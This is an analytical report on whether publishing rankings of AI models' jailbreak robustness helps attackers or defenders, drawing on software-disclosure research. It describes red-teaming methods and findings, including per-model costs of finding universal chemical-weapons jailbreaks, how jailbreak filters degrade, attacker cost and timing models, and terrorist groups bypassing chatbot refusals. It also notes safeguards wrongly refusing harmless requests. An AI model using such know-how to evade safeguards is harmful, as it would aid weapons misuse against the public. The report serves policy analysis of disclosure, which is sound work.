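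A ranking reveals less than such a record because it doesn't describe the weakness. But an attacker needs less help with a jailbreak than with a software flaw. FAR.AI adapted most of the 67 components in its attacks from public sources, so people who learn that a model is weak can already find many of the parts they need. Naming a weak model is more like naming a program that existing Metasploit modules can probably break into, so the low figure for software flaws without exploits may greatly understate the risk of a ranking.

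Project Zero's early announcements could help answer this question. Researchers could count the attacks that happen before any technical details come out, and compare the products it names with similar products it hasn't named.

### How often attackers already know

Publication does less harm if attackers already know about the flaw. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) that if hardly anyone would have found a flaw independently, a researcher who publishes it may cause attacks that would never have happened. He also found no clear evidence that years of finding and fixing flaws had noticeably reduced the number left in programs, so he saw no reason to believe disclosure reduced the total cost of break-ins.

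Two studies from 2017 estimated how often people rediscover the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that a private group had kept for its own use. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws reported in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption software OpenSSL. They estimated that a second person finds 15% to 20% of such flaws within a year.

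The estimates differ largely because the studies examined different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular products, which many people search at the same time, often with similar automated tools. The private group had kept exploitable flaws that were not yet public, and those were probably harder to find. The studies also define rediscovery differently. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only when someone made it public, while Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to the vendor. Neither method counts flaws that criminals find and keep secret, so both figures are probably too low.

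For jailbreaks, the chance of rediscovery depends heavily on the model. In FAR.AI's tests, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of components were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Someone with the same components who tried 50 random combinations would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, so keeping a single Grok jailbreak secret would do very little to stop them. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5, so a working jailbreak for that model would be much more valuable to attackers, and keeping it secret would offer more protection.

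### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits and reported them to the PHP Foundation. The case supports the argument that some maintainers act only when they are shown a working exploit, but it doesn't show that the exploit has to be public, because Calif reported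 it privately.

Technical details leaked before the patches were ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches were released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached the security company's decoy servers about 16 hours before the patches. Attempts came from nine internet addresses over roughly two days. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

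OffSeq's decoys only imitated vulnerable servers, so they could record attempted attacks but not successful break-ins. On the evening of the release, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) noted that several public exploits of varying effectiveness were already circulating, but that the available reports did not establish how many attacks had succeeded. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Four days later, Whittaker concluded that website owners had largely escaped mass hacks.

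The leak, the patches and the public exploits came so close together that no one can say how much each contributed to the attacks. Publicity also helped defenders. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, which they could do only because they had heard about the danger.

### How AI shortens the path to an exploit

Calif's work shows that AI can help experts turn a neglected bug into a working attack. In experiments, AI has also exploited known flaws on its own. In 2024 Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions, but only 7% without them. A year later, Saad Ullah and colleagues built a system of AI agents that worked from flaws' public records and produced working exploits for 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost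 of $2.77 each.

At that price, the lack of a public exploit protects users from a published flaw much less than it did when Jacobs and colleagues collected their data. A patch or a detailed advisory now gives many attackers most of what they need to build an exploit, and the 16 days that passed before the first attack in the honeypot study are no longer a safe estimate of how long users have to install a patch.

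GPT-4's results also suggest that withholding a flaw's description once protected users well. That protection is probably weaker now because newer models are much better at finding flaws without a description. An attacker who knows only which product is weak can have an AI model search it for the flaw.

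## What AI developers did after their models were shown to be breakable

The developer of a hosted model can respond to a jailbreak by blocking the exact prompt, retraining a filter to recognise similar attacks, or retraining the model itself. Software vendors can usually repair a flaw by changing the faulty lines of code, but a jailbroken model has no such lines to change.

### What a repair involves

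Blocking an exact prompt takes little work and affects few honest users, since hardly any of them would send that text. But it achieves little, because an attacker can reword the prompt. Some developers don't do even this much. Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* describes Ben-Gurion University research that found easy, well-known techniques still worked on leading models months after being discovered.

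A filter that recognises a whole class of attack works for longer, but it still becomes less effective over time. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this decline in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. Some of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked best. A filter trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

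The researchers then retrained the filter each week on its own labels. It classified new requests as jailbreaks or harmless, and they treated every label as correct. People labelled only the first month of data. At a setting that wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% and worked as well as having people label everything.

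Self-teaching fails when a completely new kind of attack appears, because a filter that mistakes the attack for a harmless request then learns to repeat the mistake. Piet and colleagues added another check, which separates a suspected jailbreak from the question it carries, attaches the jailbreak to other harmful questions, and tests whether the model answers them. This check missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%) but caught some new ones that the filter had let through. The study assumed that attackers don't know about the filter or try to get around it, so a developer facing determined attackers should expect worse results.

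Filters also wrongly refuse some harmless requests. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, it would refuse 100,000 of them at an error rate of 1%, but 10,000 at 0.1%. In the study, lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raised the miss rate only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the filter was retrained weekly, but from 2% to 4% when it wasn't retrained. A developer that keeps its filter current can therefore make it much less strict with few additional misses.

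On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave gave two examples of wrong refusals. When he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, its safeguards flagged the question as biology and switched the conversation to an older model. In the more serious case, one of OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to investigate with an open-weight model because hosted models refused to help analyse the attack. Gleave thinks excessive refusals are tolerable for developers in biology but not in cybersecurity. Writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, is similar to writing an ordinary driver, and developers earn their money from coding.

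Retraining the model is the slowest fix. Piet and colleagues note that it takes so much time and money that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. The fix may also not last, since the weakness can return in the next model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that did best in FAR.AI's July 2026 test, had been building up their defences for more than a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters on both questions and answers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI followed in July 2025 with several layers of safeguards around ChatGPT Agent. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to this period of testing and repair. No universal jailbreak had been found for the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

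Much of the testing behind these repairs was private. Davies said that the UK AI Security Institute had worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers. In both cases the institute found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them.

Researchers without such an arrangement have fewer options. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (August 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report a weapons-related jailbreak, a researcher must apply to a bounty programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and let the company grade the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

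It is unclear whether these agreements let a researcher warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), for example, reported in July that a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT's image generator also worked on Grok. The terms also discourage some testers from taking part. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, most comments on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one user with relevant interests called signing such an agreement "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, so strict secrecy may cause some jailbreaks to become public before developers fix them.

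Anthropic handles reports of cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 much more openly than weapons reports. It set up the cyber channel after the US government cut off access to the model over a reported jailbreak. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that Anthropic treats the two kinds of report differently because outside pressure was stronger in cyber, not because the risk was greater.

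Anthropic could reply that a leaked weapons recipe can never be taken back, but that would only justify keeping the model's answers secret, not the fact that a jailbreak once existed. The pressure explanation is therefore plausible, and it shows that exposure can change how a developer behaves. But the pressure here came from a government that could take the product off the market, which a publisher of rankings can't do.

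Anthropic and OpenAI had nothing to fix after FAR.AI's test. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the findings reflected sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

### Google

Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it refers people to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and it gives no confirmation that anyone has received the report. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, with a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works.

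They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides are partly right. A filter can learn a new class of attack quickly, as weekly retraining in *JailbreaksOverTime* suggests, but the strongest sets of safeguards took more than a year to build. Slow repair doesn't justify turning away a report, because a developer that needs a year to fix a problem benefits from hearing about it early.

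A broader public grade gave Google little reason to change this policy. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which accept some jailbreak reports. Meta, which excludes them like Google, got a D+, and SpaceXAI got a D−.

After FAR.AI's ranking came out, Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said it was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. Shah added that Google was constantly improving its safeguards, but did not announce a specific fix. His point about severity is fair, since Timm and colleagues chose realistic requests over the most extreme ones. But all four models received the same requests, so severity can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro was jailbroken and two competitors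 were not.

In a different test, Gray Swan broke the chemical and biological safeguards of Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon about equally often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been weak in chemistry and strong in biology on FAR.AI's test, so the similar rates might mean that Google has closed the gap. However, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, which suggests that Gray Swan's biology test is harder. Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards still failed about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's.

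### SpaceXAI, and the fear of lawsuits

SpaceXAI's bounty programme covers ordinary security flaws and directs reports about its models' behaviour to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address. The message included screenshots of several dangerous answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

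Nine months later, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons in Grok 4.5. If SpaceXAI made a fix after the message, it did not keep chemical weapons requests blocked for long. The finding doesn't prove that SpaceXAI ignored the message, because both the model and the jailbreaks were different. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment on the July ranking.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering such reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its model's risks could later help an injured person prove negligence. Leaving an email unanswered creates less of a record than having an engineer assess it in writing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, which would look the same from outside if its safety team were short-staffed.

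Developers worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against it from the start.

A public ranking makes it legally riskier for a developer to stay silent about jailbreaks. Once a newspaper has reported that a model is easy to jailbreak, its developer can hardly claim that it didn't know. A competitor's better score would also help an injured person argue that the developer could have done more. This may be one of the few ways a ranking puts pressure on a developer whose customers don't care about jailbreaks.

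### How much publicity could have contributed

The largest improvement on record came before FAR.AI's ranking. Davies reported in December 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had needed about 10 minutes to break one model, but more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to break another released six months later. Davies did not say whether the same company had made both. The testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so publishing a working attack had not been enough to get it blocked. Part of the later gain may have come from blocking well-known attacks.

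Davies credits the improvement to companies' effort and investment, not to more capable models. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The subject of the request mattered much more. For one model, the testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

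This leaves open why companies invested, though publicity could be part of the reason. By 2025 users were posting jailbreaks on social media, government testers were sending private reports, and developers had made voluntary commitments on dangerous uses. All three encouraged improvement at the same time, so its timing can't show which mattered most.

Grok's results show that a developer can improve a model's defenses in a domain without being ranked on it. Grok 4.5 came out between FAR.AI's two rounds of testing, before the ranking was public. None of the ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 was still universal on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains. The fall from ten to zero may exaggerate the improvement, because a modest drop in each attack's success rate could have taken all ten below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

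On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave explained why developers tend to build safeguards for biology first. Voluntary commitments focused on biology, and safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for use. Safe and dangerous questions are also easier to tell apart in biology than in chemistry. International conventions already name the chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. If this is right, embarrassment alone may not quickly bring safeguards in other domains up to the same standard.

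*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI update that also announced more than $30 million in new funding, says that disclosing an earlier benchmark and testing GPT-5 led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. The benchmark measured how often models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas when told to do so. FAR.AI has a reason to stress its influence while raising money, but the claim is specific, and later results partly support it.

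*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* compared newer models with FAR.AI's findings of August 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted harmful persuasion less than 10% of the time, continuing their developers' improvement. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, reversing the progress Google had made with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If disclosure did prompt Google's fix, the fix lasted for one version of the model. Publishers therefore need to test the next release as well to know whether their work has a lasting effect.

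F5 Labs' index is too unstable and too broad to show whether SpaceXAI repaired the weaknesses FAR.AI had found. Grok rose from the bottom of F5's results in August to third place by late November, which could reflect a response to the July ranking, but an earlier Grok had scored almost as high in the spring, before the ranking existed.

To test the claim properly, FAR.AI would have to compare later Grok and Gemini models with their predecessors on its own test, especially in the four domains where those predecessors did badly. It would also have to allow the developers enough time to build safeguards. FAR.AI finished testing Grok 4.5 in mid-July and published on 29 July, so SpaceXAI had about two weeks with the results before publication, compared with the 45 or 90 days that software vendors usually get. That might be long enough to build a hurried filter, but not a full set of safeguards.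 If Gleave's estimate of a year is right, a poor result in December 2026 would not yet show that publicity had failed.

### Developers that can't recall their models

FAR.AI left open-weight models out of its July ranking while it worked out a fair standard for them. It does test each leading open-weight release, and Gleave says it has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly. Under three different attacks, it gave harmful help on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of a person's time. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged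 on the new model.

The exact prompt was public, and DeepSeek could have dealt with it in its new release, but it either didn't try or didn't succeed. This counts against the view that publicity leads to repairs. Nobody can patch downloaded copies, but that only partly excuses DeepSeek. Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through the company's own hosted service, where it could have added a filter, as other developers do.

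FAR.AI reports flaws to developers when a patch is possible, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones more widely so that other companies and officials can plan around them. For an open-weight model, such a warning can help people only to decide whether to use the model and what other protections they need.

An open-weight developer has more control over a model before release, when it can limit what the model learns. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot announced this on 24 October, before publishing the model's files, and said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

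An evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, allowed it to help develop exploits. The model was less capable than its leading competitors, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The published findings may have influenced Moonshot, but so may the prospect of regulation. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before the announcement. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then, though it may have known that rules were coming.

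Removing cybersecurity data from training did not make Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards hard to break. On 9 November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of plain requests but on up to 99.4% under attack. The attack worked in every domain tested. An attacker may still get less expert help with cybersecurity from Kimi K3.1 Pro than from a model trained on the removed data. Moonshot's announcement described no similar step for chemistry or biology.

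Other research supports filtering the training data. Gleave cited work by independent researchers, the UK AI Security Institute and a project sponsored by Anthropic, and OpenAI used the method for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Gleave said filtering hasn't become standard because developers don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. Experiments on smaller models cost far less. FAR.AI can train a near-copy of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model for about $100,000, and Gleave estimated that a version with 120 billion parameters would cost around $2 million.

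## What attackers gain from knowing which model is weakest

A ranking that names a weak model may lead attackers to it until the developer fixes it. The ranking helps attackers only if it saves them work, which depends largely on how easily they could have found the weak model themselves.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, yet a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explained how each can be right in its own setting. Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help each side:

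| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain, such as facts anyone can look up | Open source, such as program code that outsiders check and improve |
| Much help to attackers | Military, such as the location of land mines | Information sharing, such as a warning that defenders need but attackers can also use |

A warning that some models are weak, without naming them, is close to the public domain case. A ranking that names the models is like the open source case if attackers could easily have worked out the order themselves and developers respond to the ranking. If attackers could not have worked out the order, the ranking is a case of information sharing.

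According to Swire, computers differ from military bases mainly in how often an attacker can try. Secrecy works best against a first attack and does much less for a firewall or a mass-market program, because attackers can probe these with little effort until they learn the weaknesses. FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks is this kind of probing, which suggests that keeping a model's weakness secret hardly protects it.

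Hosted models are a partial exception. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) argued that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't always possible, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system. A hosted model runs this way, and its developer can close the account of anyone who keeps probing. Attackers can run open-weight models as often as they need, as Aitel described.

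Swire concluded that disclosure helps most when there are many outside users, no way to warn only the friendly ones, and no authority that can make them all act. This describes the businesses that build products on the leading hosted models, though not the models' developers, since a tester could write privately to all of them in an afternoon. A public ranking may be the only practical way to warn all of those businesses.

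Attackers need to know only of a model that is weak enough, not which one is weakest. In a discussion of software flaws on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire accepted that if attackers need only good-enough information, there is less reason for secrecy.

### Do the norms of software security carry over?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. One of two master's students who rebuilt the model objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

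In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned both sides against assuming that software's lessons apply to AI. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Locksmiths had no comparable fix when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, because the only complete solution was to give up master keys.

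Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

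That conclusion applies less well to a ranking of hosted models, because the weakness is in a product that its developer can change. On most of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, such a ranking is closer to software:

| Condition | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn this anyway? | Yes, with some money and patience | Yes, since testers break nearly all of them |
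| Is the information enough for an attack? | No, the attacker still needs a jailbreak | No, but the attacker can also remove safeguards |
| Would the developer know anyway? | Probably, though not how it compares with competitors | Probably |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Yes, competitors already use one | Only partly, and mostly before release |
| Can the defence reach everyone? | Yes, through the developer's servers | No, not copies people already have |

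The third condition counts against publishing. If a developer already knows that its model is weak, the ranking gives its engineers little new information, so the benefit has to come from pressure on the developer. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel's study of a similar problem, whether a government should publish the weaknesses of nuclear power plants. Shapiro and Siegel found that the answer depends on how likely attackers are to know the weaknesses already and on whether the government can use publication to get them fixed.

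Publishing a ranking helps some attackers much more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. An expert team can test every model itself, and a beginner with no jailbreak gains little from learning which model is weakest. A ranking is most useful to someone in between, who has collected some public techniques but lacks the resources to try them on every model.

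Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" By that test, each publisher shares responsibility for what all the rankings reveal together. A publisher might argue that its own ranking does no harm because several others already name weak models, but this is the kind of excuse Shevlane and Dafoe reject.

### How much money a ranking saves an attacker

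FAR.AI estimates that finding a first universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 for Grok 4.5, $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and over $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For a rough calculation, suppose an attacker has FAR.AI's tools but knows nothing about the four models. The attacker tries them in random order and gives up on a model after spending $500 on it without success.

If an attacker tries the models in random order, each hard model has a one-in-three chance of coming before both weak ones. There are two hard models, so the attacker wastes an average of 2/3 × $500, or about $333, before reaching a weak one. The first weak model is equally likely to be Grok or Gemini, so breaking it costs $204.50 on average. The average total is about $538.

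An attacker who has read the ranking goes straight to Grok and spends $102. The ranking saves the attacker $436, of which $333 comes from avoiding the hard models and $103 from picking the cheaper weak model.

This calculation treats the averages as fixed prices, but a random search sometimes takes longer. If the cost varies as it usually does in such a search, the attacker will give up on Gemini too soon about one time in five. Allowing for this raises the saving only slightly, to about $450. Other assumptions matter more:

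| Assumption | Cost without the ranking | Cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $538 | $102 | $436 |
| Attacker already suspects Grok | $102 | $102 | $0 |
| Attacker spreads spending evenly over all four models | $306 | $102 | $204 |
| Google makes Gemini as hard to break as the top two | $852 | $102 | $750 |
| Attacker gives up after $1,000 per model | $871 | $102 | $769 |
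| Attacker skips the quick screen and gives up after $5,000 | $5,343 | $719 | $4,624 |

The row for Gemini shows that a ranking can become more useful to attackers as models improve. With *H* hard models and *W* weak ones, an attacker who picks models at random tries *H* / (*W* + 1) hard models on average before reaching a weak one. If nine out of ten models were hard, the attacker would try an average of 4.5 hard models first and waste $2,250. A publisher who decides that publishing names is harmless when most models are weak should reconsider when only one weak model is left.

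A few hundred dollars would hardly matter to an organised group, but it could decide whether a poorer attacker succeeds. An attacker who has $500 and spends it all on one model chosen at random has about a 45% chance of success. Knowing the ranking raises that chance to about 99%. Without the ranking, the attacker could spread the money over all four models and succeed about 80% of the time, which recovers much of the ranking's benefit.

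All four models withstood the search in biology, so attackers can't use the ranking to find a weak one there. The ranking might save an attacker $2,000 of fruitless searching, or discourage the attacker from starting.

Displacement, the movement of attackers from a well-defended model to a weaker one, limits the value of repairing a single model. By the same figures, if SpaceXAI made Grok as hard to break as Claude, attackers who read the ranking would move to Gemini and pay $307 instead of $102. Their cost would pass $14,200 only after Google made a similar repair. Even then, they could turn to open-weight models, which FAR.AI has always broken within a few hours.

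Attackers who are content with an open-weight model gain almost nothing from a ranking of hosted models. The ranking matters most when a hosted model is easy to jailbreak and more capable than any model attackers can download.

### The chance of getting caught

The dollar figures don't include the risk an attacker takes with every failed attempt on a well-guarded model. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says that people it catches misusing its models can lose their accounts, along with any linked ones, and that it may cooperate with the police.

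The risk of losing an account could add up quickly for attackers who try hard models. At 2 cents per request, $500 buys 25,000 requests. If each request had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a ban, a rate invented for this example, an attacker who spent $500 on one hard model would have about a 92% chance of losing an account. Half of attackers without a ranking would try a weak model first and avoid this risk. Across all possible orders, about 47% of attackers without a ranking would lose an account before reaching a weak model. Those who used the ranking would avoid the hard models altogether.

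Losing an account may be only a nuisance to a determined group, but it is a more serious setback if the developer also identifies the person behind it or warns other companies. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that information about such users is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and researchers. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine it. With such a centre, a failed attempt on Claude might help protect Grok, and a ranking that steered attackers away from Claude would do more harm than it does now.

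Developers can also use failed attacks to train their filters. A ranking that steers attackers away from the best-defended models leaves the developers of those models with fewer examples. The developer of the weakest model would receive more, but may be the least prepared to use them.

### What real attackers have done

The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the findings. Former members said the group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for tasks including designing explosives and planning attacks.

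Both main factions had specialist AI units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users tried to get around the restriction or asked outside trainers for help. A former commander said, "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions." The groups switched accounts when a company closed one or when they thought one was no longer safe.

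This group already had much of what a ranking offers. It could try several chatbots at once, and foreign jihadists taught its commanders how to jailbreak them. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Shevlane and Dafoe treat sharing among attackers as a reason publication may add little, because what one attacker discovers soon reaches others. But a ranking would spread the same way, since one trainer who read it could pass the result to every group in the network.

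The study is limited evidence about rankings. It relies on former members' memories, and it doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test the methods on current safeguards. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, although HSToday dates some of the training sessions as late as 2025. Most of the current rankings did not exist then.

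Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company don't make society safer if other companies don't care about safety. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she said. That is the strongest argument for displacement, but the published findings describe attackers switching accounts more clearly than they describe attackers leaving models with strong safeguards for models with weak ones. A group that subscribes to six chatbots may choose among them for their skills, language or price as well as their safeguards.

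Weak models also seem common enough for attackers to find by chance. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a study suggesting that about a third of chatbots might help extremists who ask in the right way. At that rate, someone who picked chatbots at random would be refused twice on average before finding one that helped.

Developers' threat reports show attackers choosing models for reasons other than how easily they can be jailbroken. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations. The group presumably wanted Claude's coding ability, which a jailbreak ranking doesn't measure. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organizations, which also illustrates the risk to attackers of using a closely monitored model.

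Other criminals let a seller choose the model. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported on two chatbots that sellers had advertised as WormGPT on the criminal forum BreachForums. One ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and both used added instructions to bypass the models' safeguards. A ranking might help the operator of such a service, though not its customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that people who find jailbreaks may sell them on a black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them.

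There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using a public ranking to choose a model. This is only weak evidence that rankings are harmless, because most are new and a developer that bans an attacker can see the attacker's prompts but not whether the attacker had read a ranking. Arguments for and against the idea that rankings serve as target lists therefore both rest on reasoning about the time and money attackers need.

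### Using a jailbreak now or saving it

An attacker who has found a strong jailbreak must also decide when to use it. Waiting for a more capable model could let the attacker do more damage, but the jailbreak may stop working before that model arrives. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple model of this choice with two quantities. The half-life, *h*, is the number of months after which the jailbreak has an even chance of still working. The doubling time, *τ*, is how long AI capabilities take to double.

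The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value for the attacker. If a jailbreak would earn a criminal $100 today, it would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, provided it still worked. The expected value of waiting Δ months, as a multiple of today's value, is the chance that the jailbreak survives times the growth in what it can earn:

2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*).

This is largest when Δ = *h*/0.693 − *τ*, or when Δ = 0 if that value is negative. The essay sets *τ* to 4.3 months, based on the evaluator METR's measure of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks.

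| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Chance it still works then | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | $100 |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | $100 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | $122 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | $190 |

An attacker benefits from saving a jailbreak for later only if its half-life is longer than about three months. If AI capabilities doubled faster, that threshold would be shorter and waiting would be more attractive.

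If faster repair cut the half-life from 12 months to 3, the attacker's expected earnings would fall from $190 to $100, but the attack would come now instead of 13 months later. A ranking that led developers to repair models faster could therefore cause an early rise in attacks, as people used jailbreaks they had been saving. That rise would look like evidence against the ranking, even if the later attacks it replaced would have done more damage.

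The result depends heavily on how the value of misuse grows. If it doubled along with capabilities, an attacker with a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always gain by waiting another month, and so would never use the jailbreak. If it levelled off because the attacker wanted only one recipe that today's models can already provide, the attacker would have little reason to wait. The essay acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than it assumes.

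The formula also gives a jailbreak the same half-life whether or not anyone uses it, although use should make discovery more likely, according to the essay. An attacker who can quietly use a jailbreak many times doesn't face a simple choice between using it now and saving it for later. Developers also don't always fix jailbreaks. DeepSeek left a public one working from one model to the next, so an attacker could have used it on the old model and again on the new one.

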